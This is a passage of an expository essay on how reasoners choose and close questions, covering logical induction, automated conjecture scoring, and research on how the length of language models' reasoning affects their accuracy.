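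### Does knowing the answer close the question?

After choosing a question, the mathematician also has to decide when she is finished with it. Friedman distinguishes between opening a question, actively investigating it and closing it. A question is open for someone as long as she is curious or wonders about it. Friedman lists several factors in choosing which open questions to investigate, including how curious the person is, how valuable the answer would be, how likely she is to get it and how hard the investigation would be. Friedman doesn't say how to combine them.

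She also thinks that a person's open questions should fit together. If you wonder whether Joe or Ali went to the party, you should plausibly wonder about at least one of them individually. In logic, this requirement could generate a great many questions. Someone who wonders whether a long conjunction is a tautology should presumably wonder about some of its parts, but needn't have considered all of them.

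In *Why Suspend Judging?*, Friedman (2017) defends an ignorance norm for closing a question, under which nobody should know the answer and still be wondering about the question. This seems right in simple cases. For example, it would be odd to keep wondering whether 17 is prime if you know that it is.

The norm doesn't forbid wondering about a question just because the answer follows from what someone knows. Until the student draws up her truth table, she doesn't know that Peirce's Law is a tautology, so she may wonder whether it is. Only a logically omniscient reasoner would have to stop wondering about logic altogether.

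Critics of the norm, such as Avery Archer, argue that people can properly wonder about things they know. A mathematician who finishes a correct proof, knows that the theorem is true, and goes through the proof again the next morning seems careful rather than confused. If her credence in the theorem is 0.99, the second check can still improve it.

Friedman could say that the mathematician doesn't yet know the theorem, but then anyone with reason to recheck a result doesn't know it, which is a demanding standard. A better reply is that she is asking a different question, such as whether the fourth step is valid. This fits some cases, but she may be checking that step to make sure of the theorem. Friedman also holds that wondering about a question involves suspending judgment on it. But the mathematician might well keep relying on the theorem in other work while she rechecks it, and she doesn't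 seem to have suspended judgment.

A more permissive norm allows inquiry into a question unless it is rational to be sure that inquiring won't improve one's position. This norm permits the second check. It also permits a mathematician to look for the largest pair of twin primes (primes that differ by 2) when she doesn't know whether a largest pair exists. A norm that required her to know the question had an answer would forbid her search.

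However, permission to recheck doesn't make rechecking worthwhile. With a credence of 0.99, she has an expected inaccuracy of 0.0099, so she can't expect to gain more than that even from a perfect check. She can expect to gain 0.25 from forty hours' work on the lemma. If the theorem and the lemma have equal weight, the check is a better use of her time only if it takes less than about an hour and a half. If the theorem has ten times the weight, perhaps because many other results depend on it, she could reasonably spend almost sixteen hours on the check. On this approach, she doesn't have to decide whether she knows the theorem. She can leave it alone while she has better things to do, and reopen the question if someone finds a mistake in a similar proof.

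Accuracy doesn't explain everything mathematicians do with settled questions, though. Carl Friedrich Gauss published six proofs of the law of quadratic reciprocity, a theorem about the remainders of square numbers. The later proofs can't have made him much more accurate about whether the law was true. A natural explanation is that he wanted to understand why it was true, or to find methods that would work elsewhere. Pérez Carballo leaves "why" questions for later work because his method requires a list of a question's possible answers, and it is often unclear what those are for a "why" question.

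### How programs have scored conjectures

Programs that look for new mathematics can produce true statements, many of them trivial, much faster than anyone can read them, so their designers have had to write down what makes a statement worth keeping.

An early example is AM, a program Douglas Lenat described in 1976. It began with about a hundred elementary concepts, mainly about sets, and a few hundred rules of thumb. It kept a list of possible tasks, scored each based on the reasons for doing it, and worked on the one with the highest score. AM arrived at the concept of a prime number and at Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. But Lenat had written the rules of thumb, so the scores partly reflected his own sense of what was interesting.

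Siemion Fajtlowicz's program Graffiti, which he began in the 1980s, used a simpler rule. It made conjectures about graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. A typical conjecture gives an upper limit for some quantity, and the program kept it only if it passed two tests:

1. The limit is correct for every graph in the program's memory.
2. For at least one of those graphs, it is lower than every limit the program has already accepted.

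For example, consider the largest number of points in a graph, no two of which are joined by a line. Let n be the total number of points, and let m be the largest number of lines, no two of which share a point. Suppose the program has three graphs stored and already uses n − 1 as an upper limit on the first number.

| Graph | Actual value | n − 1 (accepted) | n | n − 2 | n − m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
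| Triangle | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Square | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| One point joined to four others | 4 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 |

The program rejects n because n is never lower than n − 1. It rejects n − 2 because that limit is wrong for the third graph. It keeps n − m, which is correct for all three graphs and is lower than n − 1 for the square.

The second test handles one version of the problem well, because it excludes n, n + 1, n + 2 and the other weaker limits that follow from an accepted one. But it measures only whether a conjecture adds something to the earlier ones, so a new limit on a quantity that nobody cares about would also pass.

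More recent systems learn what to look for. In *STP* (2025), Dong and Ma train a language model both to propose conjectures and to prove them. The training favours conjectures that the model can only just prove. This is a sensible way to choose practice problems, but a difficult problem, such as multiplying two fifty-digit numbers by hand, need not be important.

In *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025), Tsoukalas and colleagues use a language model to write and improve the scoring rules. They judge a rule by how well it leads their system to known concepts in elementary number theory and finite fields, which are number systems with finitely many elements. This test doesn't depend on one programmer's preferences, but it relies on the judgment of the mathematicians who thought those concepts worth developing. It can't directly show whether a rule would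 give a high score to an important concept that nobody has thought of yet.

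## What does logical induction leave undecided?

Graffiti's tests pick out conjectures worth keeping, but they don't determine how confident a reasoner should be in them. She needs such credences to decide what to work on, and in the examples so far they have mostly been guesses. For instance, Jonas treated sixteen columns as equally likely. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that gives every sentence of a formal language a credence and improves these credences as it runs. The theory covers credences in great detail but leaves open which questions to work on.

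### Credences as prices

A reasoner's credences can be represented as prices in a market for shares of sentences. A share pays $1 if its sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and the reasoner has to buy and sell at whatever prices she posts. A price of 70 cents represents a credence of 0.7. She posts new prices each day, and Pₙ(φ) is the price of the sentence φ on day n.

She also receives theorems from a deductive process, a computable procedure that supplies finitely many proved sentences each day and never withdraws any. Garrabrant and colleagues compare it to a community of mathematicians who submit machine-checked proofs to a database. Dₙ is the set of sentences supplied by day n. In their standard example, Dₙ contains each theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters.

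A world is still open on day n if every sentence in Dₙ is true in it and its truth values follow the rules for connectives like "and" and "not". As in Hacking's theory, a logically impossible world can still be open because the process has not yet proved enough to exclude it.

A trader is a rule for buying and selling shares each day in response to the prices so far. It is efficiently computable if a program can write out its instructions for day n in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Its orders must also change continuously with the prices. Otherwise, given a sentence that says its own price today is below 50 cents, a trader could buy below 50 cents, sell at any other price, and profit whatever the price was. If the trader must move gradually from buying to selling, there is a price in between at which it does neither, and the reasoner can set that price.

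To define exploitation, add up a trader's cash and shares on day n and work out what they are worth in each open world. The trader exploits the market if, over all days and open worlds, these amounts have a lower limit but no upper limit. In symbols, the set

{ W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) : n ≥ 1 and W is open on day n }

is bounded below but not above, where Tᵢ is the trade on day i and W(…) is its net value in world W.

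Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, a trader buys one share a day, and the deductive process proves the sentence on day 10. On day 9, the trader has spent $4.50 and could still lose it all. On day 10, the trader's ten shares have cost $5 and are worth $10 in every world that the deductive process has not ruled out. The trader then gains another 50 cents a day forever, so it exploits the market.

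A trader can even gain from sentences that nobody will ever settle. Suppose the process proves "φ or ψ" but can never prove either part. If shares in φ cost 20 cents and shares in ψ cost 30 cents, a trader can buy one of each for 50 cents, and the pair is worth at least $1 in every open world.

A market is called a logical inductor if it satisfies the logical induction criterion, which requires that no efficiently computable trader exploit the market relative to a given deductive process. The betting argument for omniscience lets the bookmaker use any logical fact. The criterion weakens that argument by requiring the bookmaker to find its bets quickly.

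Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process. Each day, their algorithm limits what each trader on a growing list can lose, combines the traders' orders, and searches for prices at which the combined orders make almost no money.

### Settling down, and getting ahead of the proofs

The price of every sentence converges. Suppose the price of φ fell below 40 cents and rose above 60 cents infinitely often. A trader could buy one share each time the price was low and sell it the next time the price was high. The trader would gain at least 20 cents per round and never risk more than 40 cents, so it would exploit the market. (The full proof makes the trader's orders continuous.) Similar arguments show that the price of every theorem converges to $1 if the deductive process eventually rules out every world inconsistent with the theory.

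A reasoner could achieve that much by waiting for proofs. The more interesting result concerns theorems that are easy to list but hard to prove. If an efficient program can write out a sequence of theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, then

Pₙ(φₙ) → 1 as n → ∞.

A program might always output 0, 1 or 2 even though no single proof covers every input. Running the program on input n proves the nth case, but this takes longer as n grows. The sentence "the output for n is 0, 1 or 2" is easy to write down, so for large enough n the inductor is confident of it by day n, even if the deductive process needs until day 2ⁿ to prove it. If the sentence's price on day n were below 95 cents for infinitely many n, a trader could repeatedly buy a share, wait for the proof, and make at least 5 cents.

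Garrabrant and colleagues compare the inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, to whom Srinivasa Ramanujan sent results without proofs. After verifying enough of them, Hardy could reasonably trust the next one before checking it.

Logical inductors also learn to assign about 10% credence to the claim that a remote digit of π is a 7, assuming that no efficient method predicts such digits. The theory therefore provides the credence that Savage's gambler needed, but it doesn't settle whether the digit is worth computing.

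### Two ways of proving the same theorems

The logical induction criterion takes the deductive process as given. It sets a standard for the prices based on what the process has proved, but none for choosing what to prove.

Suppose a mathematician wants to know whether a conjecture C is true. C follows from three lemmas. She could use either of two deductive processes, each of which proves one sentence a day for the first 1,000,004 days.

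| Days | Direct process | Padded process |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | The three lemmas, then "if the lemmas are true, so is C" | 1 + 1 = 2, 1 + 2 = 3, 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 4 = 5 |
| 5–1,000,000 | Sums, starting with 1 + 1 = 2 | More sums |
| 1,000,001–1,000,004 | The last four of a million sums | The three lemmas, then "if the lemmas are true, so is C" |
| Afterwards | All other theorems, in order of proof length | The same |

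By day 4, the direct process has excluded every world in which C is false, while the padded process still allows some of those worlds after a million days. Anyone who cares about C should prefer the direct process, but a logical inductor exists over each process, with the same guarantees.

Any market that is a logical inductor over one process is also a logical inductor over the other. From day 1,000,004 onwards, the two processes have proved the same sentences and so allow the same worlds. Before then, a trader can make only finitely many trades and can gain or lose only a limited amount. Whether its gains have an upper limit therefore depends on the later days, when the processes agree.

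The padding could also go on forever. A process could put ten sums before the first useful theorem, a hundred before the second, a thousand before the third, and so on. It would still prove every theorem eventually, which is all the guarantees require.

The order of the proofs may not matter much for the later members of a long list of similar theorems, because an inductor learns to price them accurately before its deductive process proves them. But C is a single sentence, and for a single theorem the result about lists guarantees only that its price converges to $1 in the limit.

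### What the criterion says about the first thousand days

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if two markets differ on only finitely many days, then either both are logical inductors or neither is. In their example, someone sets every price in a market to zero on the 23rd day. If the market was a logical inductor before, it still is, because a trader must gain without limit to exploit a market, and one bad day offers only a limited gain.

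The same holds if the mathematician can run her market for exactly a thousand days and her prices are bad on every one. She could price every theorem at zero and every contradiction at $1 throughout, and some logical inductor would begin with exactly those prices. The criterion therefore doesn't constrain her beliefs within any fixed number of days, and it can't be used to show that she used those days badly.

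A particular algorithm might still do well early on, so one could ask how long it needs. There is no general way to calculate this. Suppose a program could compute, for every sentence and every margin, a day after which the price would stay within that margin of $1 if the sentence were a theorem. Then we could find out whether any sentence is a theorem by running two searches at once:

1. Look for a proof of the sentence.
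2. Look for a margin and a day on which the price is lower than the program allows for a theorem.

If the sentence is a theorem, the first search succeeds. If it isn't, its price settles below $1, as Garrabrant and colleagues also prove, so the second search succeeds for a small enough margin. One search would always finish, so we could decide whether any given sentence of arithmetic is a theorem, which is known to be impossible. So if a conjecture has stood at 60 cents for a thousand days, the mathematician has no general method for calculating how much longer to wait before concluding that it isn't a theorem.

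*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) makes the related complaint that the theory gives no effective estimates of how much computation a reasoner will need for various tasks. Someone choosing between two proofs needs such estimates.

Garrabrant and colleagues don't intend their algorithm for practical use. They compare it to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which no computer can carry out but which resembles many practical methods for combining the advice of several predictors. The comparison is a fair defence of logical induction as an account of good credences in the long run, but it doesn't help with choosing questions, because logical induction contains no rule for choosing them that a practical method could approximate.

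*Logical Induction* lists seventeen properties that people have wanted from a theory of logical uncertainty and claims to achieve the first twelve. One of the other five, which it traces to Savage, is that a reasoner should be able to concentrate on the claims that matter to a decision and spend no more effort on them than necessary. The paper acknowledges that its algorithm does not "think about what to think about", uses its resources inefficiently and has poor convergence bounds. Someone curious about Goldbach's conjecture can't direct the algorithm to work on related sentences, because it has "no obvious mechanism for steering its deliberations".

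The algorithm also divides its own computation arbitrarily. It considers traders in the order they appear on a list, and each trader checks for some pattern in the prices. A trader that could detect the connection between the lemmas and C might be tenth on the list or ten-billionth. The criterion can be met with either order, just as it can be met with any order of the proofs.

### Using the prices to choose a computation

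A natural remedy is to use an inductor's prices as the credences in the formula for the value of a computation. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine an algorithm that consults a partly trained inductor as it allocates its computing time, and sometimes decides that its time is best spent training the inductor further. They call the idea purely speculative and prove nothing about it.

A logical inductor's prices would certainly fill one gap. The student in the earlier example could win £10 by judging a theorem correctly, and could first settle a lemma for £3, but had no view on how the two were connected. An inductor prices combinations of the two statements as well as each one alone. Suppose the prices, used as her credences, are 0.45 for both being true, 0.45 for both being false, and 0.05 for each of the other two cases. If she settles the lemma, she will then have a 90% chance of judging the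 theorem correctly, so she expects £9 − £3 = £6. She expects only £5 if she guesses now, so she should settle the lemma first.

The reasoner also needs to know how likely her work is to succeed. A logical inductor can help with this too, because it assigns probabilities to sentences such as "this program will find a proof of the lemma within a million steps."

Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that a logical inductor learns to trust its future credences. This is close to Skyrms's condition for thinking to do no harm, but his condition is for thinking that uses no resources, and the student's thinking does use them.

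All these results describe the long run, but the student has to choose today. On any given day, the prices of the four combinations might not even add up to £1, let alone reflect the real connection between the lemma and the theorem. She would also have to predict how proving the lemma would change the theorem's price, but Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) say in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, the shorter version of their work, that the way their inductor updates its beliefs is not very transparent. Running the inductor also takes time, so she again has to decide how long to spend deciding what to do.

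If the student acts on the prices, her choices will determine which sentences get proved, so the deductive process will depend on the market. This seems compatible with the construction, as long as each day's proofs depend only on earlier prices. But she might neglect some theorems forever, and the guarantees could then fail for them. She could prevent this by spending every tenth day working through a systematic list of all proofs. The guarantees would then hold whatever she did on the other nine days, so they can't help her decide how to use those days well.

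Researchers have also considered letting a learner choose which programs to run on a computer. In a version sketched in 2019, the learner gets rewards from its environment and already knows that computations give consistent answers. Suppose it discovers that part of its environment behaves like a program that takes too long to run when the learner has to act. In its free time, the learner could look for a faster program that always gives the same output. Whether two programs always agree is a logical question, and the learner would have a reason to investigate it because the answer would bring higher rewards. The sketch has no worked-out proof, and it takes the rewards and the learner's initial assumptions as given.

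### Learning which advice to follow

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, prove results about choices as well as credences. Their agent faces a sequence of decisions. Each time, it picks one of finitely many options, estimates the reward it will get, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. It can also consult a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. A boundedly rational inductive agent meets two conditions:

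1. It does not overestimate. In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than its rewards.
2. It rejects a hypothesis only for a reason. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must test it by following its advice on some occasions. In those tests, the total reward must fall short of the total promised by an amount that grows without limit.

Either condition is easy to meet alone. For example, an agent can meet the first by always choosing badly and expecting little. Meeting both requires it to choose well. Suppose each decision is between a fixed payment and a bet on a remote binary digit of π, which pays 1 if the digit is 1 and nothing if it is 0. A hypothesis that recommends the payment and promises exactly that amount always earns what it promises, so after some point the agent's estimate can't be lower than the payment. If the agent can't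 predict the digits, a hypothesis that recommends the bet and promises 0.49 will earn more than that on average, so the estimate can't stay below 0.49 either. The same is true of any promise below 1/2. Because the agent doesn't overestimate, it must earn what it estimates. It can do this only by almost always taking the payment when it is above 1/2 and the bet when the payment is below 1/2.

Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such an agent with an auction. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the money it has. The winner decides what the agent does, pays its bid and collects the reward. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance, so even one that has lost all its money can eventually bid again. The total allowance per round shrinks towards zero, which keeps the agent from overestimating its rewards in the long run. The agent needs only slightly more computing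 time than the hypotheses it considers.

"A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality" doesn't present its criterion as a theory of which logical questions to investigate, but one can apply it that way by treating a computation as part of an option. Suppose an agent faces a long series of true-or-false questions in logic and gets a reward of 1 for each correct answer. By guessing, it earns 0.5 on average. If it first runs a check that reduces its reward by 0.1, it answers correctly 80% of the time and earns 0.7 on average. Now suppose one hypothesis recommends checking and predicts an average reward of 0.69. As long as the questions on which the agent tests this advice are not unusually hard, its average reward on them will exceed the prediction. The criterion then doesn't allow the agent to reject the hypothesis forever, so the agent will eventually earn at least 0.69 on average. It learns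 a rule of thumb about when to compute, without needing a model of what each computation might show.

The required tests also address a problem with using an inductor's credences to choose actions. An agent that avoids an action because it expects a bad result may never find out what would have happened. Oesterheld and colleagues report that simply maximising expected utility with an inductor's credences fails for this kind of reason. Their own agent has to keep trying advice it rejects, as long as that advice keeps coming with a prediction of a better result.

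The theory still takes much as given, including the decisions, the rewards and the set of hypotheses. A mathematician who studies primes for their own sake gets no outside reward, so someone would have to assign a reward to each result, which raises the problem of weights again. The agent also considers only the reward for its present decision. If a lemma doesn't help with that decision but would help with fifty later problems, the agent has no reason to prove it. This repeats the mistake of one-step evaluation, with a whole decision as the step. Treating all fifty problems as one decision would avoid the mistake, but someone would have to know in advance which problems belonged together.

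Both conditions also concern only the long run, so an agent can meet them even if it wastes its first thousand decisions. Oesterheld and colleagues think some limit of this kind is unavoidable. They say there can be no theory of how best to use ten hours on a particular computer to approximately solve whatever problem one is given.

The paper doesn't prove this claim, which is most convincing if "any given problem" means each problem taken separately. As in Watson's case, the best program for a single question just states the answer, and no general theory could identify that program without answering the question. But the claim doesn't rule out advice for a specified range of problems. For example, a student with ten hours and a hundred past exam papers could compare two ways of dividing her time by trying each on fifty of them.

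## What happens when machines are given more time to reason?

The student has only a hundred past papers, but a researcher can give a program thousands of problems, vary how long it reasons, and count the right answers. The first surprising result came at the start of the 1980s, when the computer scientists Dana Nau and Donald Beal independently showed that a game-playing program can choose worse moves when it looks further ahead, an effect Nau called pathology.

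### Looking further ahead and playing worse

A chess program usually can't search to the end of the game. It looks a certain number of moves ahead and estimates how good each resulting position is. It then passes these estimates back up the tree of moves, taking the best one at each of its own turns and the worst at each of its opponent's.

A model similar to Beal's shows how this can go wrong. Suppose every position offers two moves and is either a win or a loss for the player whose turn it is. It is a win if at least one move leaves the opponent in a lost position. Suppose also that 61.8% of positions are wins, the proportion that stays constant at every level of the tree, and that the program misjudges one position in ten, at random.

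If the player to move has really lost, both moves lead to positions that the opponent wins. A program that looks one move ahead sees this only if it judges both positions correctly, which has a probability of 0.9² = 0.81. So its error rate on lost positions rises from 10% to 19%. On won positions it falls to about 7%, which isn't enough to compensate. Repeating the calculation gives these overall rates:

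| Moves looked ahead | Positions misjudged |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% |
| 1 | 11.7% |
| 2 | 14.1% |
| 3 | 16.0% |
| 4 | 19.3% |

The errors compound because the program picks whichever move looks best, and a move may look best only because of an error. The program also treats each estimate as certain, as the student did with the 70% reliable verdict.

Nau found the same effect in a simple game on a board covered with random ones and zeros. The players take turns cutting the board in half, one vertically and the other horizontally, and keeping one half. The last square decides the winner. His program chose worse moves the deeper it searched.

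Chess programs don't behave like this. In the early 1980s, Ken Thompson matched versions of his program Belle against each other, and the versions that searched deeper were stronger. One reason is that neighbouring chess positions are alike. A player who is a queen ahead usually has many winning moves, so the program has to misjudge all of them to miss the win. If the two moves from every position in the model were equally good, looking two moves ahead would reduce the error rate from 10% to below 4%. When Nau changed his board game so that neighbouring positions had related values, the pathology disappeared.

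Judea Pearl, another computer scientist, gave a second reason why looking ahead helps in chess. A deeper search reaches more checkmates and other positions whose value the program knows for certain. The benefit therefore depends on features of chess, and someone with a different problem would have to check whether it has similar features.

### When longer reasoning helps language models

Language models produce text in small units called tokens, each a little shorter than a word on average. Since 2024, developers have trained many models to write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The number of tokens in that chain roughly measures how long the model reasons.

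A model can use more computing time by writing a longer chain of reasoning, by writing several complete answers and voting among them, or by searching through partly finished answers. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) warns against treating these methods as interchangeable, because they fail in different ways. Most of the evidence below concerns the length of a single chain.

More reasoning can help a great deal. *s1* (2025) reports a model that correctly answered 57% of the questions in a 2024 American mathematics competition using about 7,300 tokens of reasoning. But the gains from the methods it tested eventually levelled off, or the reasoning became too long for the model to handle.

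The effect was larger in *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026), which tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on 300 logic puzzles at several settings of reasoning effort. At the highest setting, the model solved 81 times as many puzzles as it did with no reasoning. However, 35% of the requests at that setting returned no answer because of timeouts and other technical errors.

Failures like these can make reasoning look less useful than it is. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that accuracy may stop rising because of a time limit or a cap on turns, rather than because more time wouldn't help.

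### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which more reasoning makes models worse, and tested nine models from 2025. In the simplest task, a prompt says that you have an apple and an orange, adds some irrelevant statements about probabilities, and asks how many fruits you have. The answer is always 2. Another version uses irrelevant computer code instead. A separate task consists of zebra puzzles, in which the solver uses a list of clues to place people and their properties in a grid.

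The researchers varied the length of reasoning in two ways. In the controlled version, they asked the model to use a smaller or larger budget of tokens. In the natural version, they didn't mention a budget, collected five answers to each question, and compared the shorter answers with the longer ones. These were the controlled results for two of the models as reasoning grew longer:

| Task | Claude Opus 4 | OpenAI's o3 |
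|---|---|---|
| Counting, with irrelevant mathematics | Fell from nearly 100% to 85–90% | Fairly stable |
| Counting, with irrelevant code | Fell from nearly 100% to about 80% | Rose |
| Zebra puzzles | Rose, fell, then recovered | No clear trend, except a rise on the largest grids |

Some declines were larger in the natural version. On the counting questions with five irrelevant statements, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% in its shortest answers to 30% in its longest.

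The models' chains of reasoning for the counting questions often included the simple answer but then returned to the irrelevant details. The models also misapplied familiar solutions. One question begins like the birthday paradox, about the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, but asks only how many rooms there are. The models recognised the paradox and tried to solve it. Adding irrelevant statements to these questions tended to make the models more accurate, apparently because the paradox became harder to recognise.

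Another task was to predict students' grades from facts about their lives. With no reasoning, Claude Opus 4 relied mainly on hours of study, which is the best predictor in the data. With more reasoning, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, and its predictions became less accurate. Showing it 8 or 16 students with their actual grades largely prevented this, because the examples gave it some evidence about which facts mattered. More reasoning alone couldn't provide that evidence.

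These declines are real but limited. The researchers designed the tasks to produce declines, and found none on standard arithmetic tests. In the controlled version, asking a model to think very hard may also suggest that the question has a catch, so the request itself might cause some of the decline. The developers of these models have since released much stronger ones, which may not have the same weaknesses.

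Later work partly confirms the result. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) repeated the natural comparison on four other tests. Without distracting material, longer answers were less accurate on two tests and more accurate on the other two. When the researchers added misleading documents, longer answers were less accurate on every test and for every model. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) describes accuracy rising with length at first, then falling as the output becomes repetitive. A survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), cites several studies that found the same rise and fall.

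How soon the decline begins seems to depend on training. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that some training methods produce models that can stay coherent through long reasoning and benefit from it on hard tasks, while others produce models that do better with short reasoning at any difficulty.

### Hard questions get long answers

Longer answers are often less accurate simply because hard questions take more reasoning and models get them wrong more often. Similarly, a hospital's longest-staying patients may have the worst outcomes, but this doesn't show that the stay harmed them. *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (2025) compares four models across areas of mathematics and finds that longer chains of reasoning often go with lower accuracy, but this comparison can't separate the effect of length from the difficulty of the area.

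Comparing several answers to the same question removes this problem but leaves another. In a comment on a LessWrong post about *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, a reader objected that a model's confusion on one attempt might cause both the long answer and the mistake. This is a good objection to the natural comparison, but a much weaker one to the controlled comparison, where Gema and colleagues averaged all the answers given under each requested budget. A confused answer is counted under the budget the researchers requested, however long it turns out to be.

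In *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, Wang and Reid (2026) drew many answers to the same question from each of 25 models. They then paired a shorter answer with one at least 1.5 times as long that another language model judged to follow the same plan. One small model showed a correlation of −0.25 between length and accuracy without this matching, and almost none with it. On a set of competition problems, the longer answers from 13 independently trained reasoning models were only half a percentage point less accurate than the shorter ones.

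One family of models did gain about two points from longer reasoning. Extra text that checked the result tended to appear when the longer answer was right and the shorter one wrong, while text that only elaborated on earlier steps made no difference. This suggests that the content of the reasoning matters much more than its length.

But Wang and Reid's pairs hold the plan fixed, so their result shows only that it rarely matters how long a model takes to carry out a given plan. A mathematician who decides to keep working often does so to try a different approach, and the result doesn't show whether looking for a better plan would help.

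The benefit of longer reasoning also depends on how likely the model was to succeed. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) sorts questions by how often a model can solve them. The model was nearly always right on the easiest questions and nearly always wrong on the hardest, at any length. Length made a clear difference only on questions it could sometimes solve, where the best length was close to or slightly below the average for its correct answers. This fits the theory of the value of computation, in which reasoning has no value if it can't change the result. Confusion could still explain part of the pattern, because nobody controlled how long the model reasoned.

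### How much of the reasoning is unnecessary?

Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, measured how early a model could have stopped reasoning. They cut off 1,880 correct chains of reasoning from four models after the first step, then after the second, and so on, and made the model answer immediately each time. They counted every step after the point where the model first answered correctly as redundant.

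On average, between 61% and 93% of the reasoning steps were redundant, depending on the model and the test. DeepSeek R1's chains on competition problems had 21 steps on average, but half of those chains could have ended by the second step. Even on the hardest of these problems, every model averaged at least 46% redundant steps.

These figures overstate the waste, because they depend on knowing the right answer. Suppose a model's first answer is right 80% of the time, and further checking would raise this to 95%. The checking is redundant in four cases out of five, but the model can't tell in advance which ones. Whether the checks are worthwhile depends on how much time they take and how much a mistake matters, as it did for the mathematician who rechecked her proof.

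Zhai and colleagues also offer an explanation for long chains. Developers usually train these models by rewarding correct answers, however long the chain. They prove that under any such reward, it is never optimal to stop after a finite expected time. Good's theorem suggests why, since a reasoner never expects to lose by getting more information when there is no penalty for getting it. However, the result can apply only where further steps keep improving the chance of a right answer, and further steps sometimes reduced that chance on the counting questions. The proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty for length from the reward.

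### Training a model to reason when it is worth it

De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, had already used such a penalty, basing their reward on Russell and Wefald's value of computation. Write x for a question, y for its correct answer and z for a chain of reasoning. The reward for the chain is

R = log π(y | z, x) − log π(y | x) − γ · l(z).

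Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives the correct answer without the chain, and π(y | z, x) is the probability with it. l(z) is the number of tokens in the chain, and γ sets the penalty for each token.

A chain of reasoning that raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.2 to 0.8 increases its log probability by log 4, or about 1.39. A chain that raises it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds only about 0.12, so it has to be less than a tenth as long to achieve the same gain per unit of length.

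Russell and Wefald's value of computation is an expectation that the reasoner forms before running the computation, whereas De Sabbata and colleagues calculate their reward after each chain of reasoning, using the known answer. Training on thousands of scored chains should teach the model to recognise the kinds of question on which reasoning tends to be worth the computation it uses.

For each training question, the model wrote four chains. The researchers kept those that scored above the average for that question, trained the model on them, and repeated the process for five rounds. The questions came from tests of school science, common sense, school arithmetic and logical deduction. The table gives averages over these tests. STaR is an earlier method that trains a model on chains that led to correct answers, regardless of length.

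| Model | Method | Accuracy | Tokens of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Worked examples in the prompt | 34.8% | 262 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | STaR | 47.4% | 223 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Value-of-computation reward | 50.1% | 171 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Worked examples in the prompt | 56.4% | 254 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | STaR | 61.9% | 215 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Value-of-computation reward | 63.5% | 146 |

The new reward reduced the amount of reasoning by 23% and 32% compared with STaR. The differences in accuracy between the two methods are within the margin of error, so the reduction is the clearer result. The models also learned to vary how much they reasoned. The smaller one wrote up to half as much on questions it could answer without reasoning as on the others.

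These were small models on fairly easy tests, but later researchers have found similar effects elsewhere. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) describes a model that answers questions about sound. Before training, its accuracy fell sharply as it reasoned for longer. After training that rewarded the quality of its reasoning, accuracy rose with length to a peak of 76.5%. Adding a penalty for overthinking raised the peak to 77.1%, with reasoning only 35 to 40 tokens long.

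*Adaptive Look, Flexible Thought* (2026) trains a model that reasons about images. The trained model writes its shortest chains of reasoning for easy questions and its longest for hard ones, but a hopeless question warrants little reasoning, however hard it is. On tests that mainly require seeing an image correctly, the study found no clear relation between the length of reasoning and accuracy, presumably because writing more doesn't correct a mistake about what is in the picture.

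All this training concerns how long to work on a question someone else has chosen. A reasoner with many questions and limited time also has to decide which ones to work on.

### Sixty-eight open problems at $300 each

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test of AI systems on 68 open conjectures posed or studied by Paul Erdős. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, asked the mathematician Thomas Bloom to choose problems that were important and difficult. The systems had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Each system had one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours.

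Of the five systems tested, only a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved any, and it solved two. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, also report further attempts with the same model, many of them with larger budgets. These are all its solutions:

| Problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47, $84, $150, $183, $218, $271 |
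| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154, $194, $247, $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405, $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The costs include writing the proof in Lean, which can take far more work than finding it. When an OpenAI model settled another of Erdős's conjectures, its proof was 18 pages long, but the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines because it had to include a proof of a deep result that Lean's library lacked. Some attempts may therefore have failed because the money ran out during formalisation, even though the idea was right.

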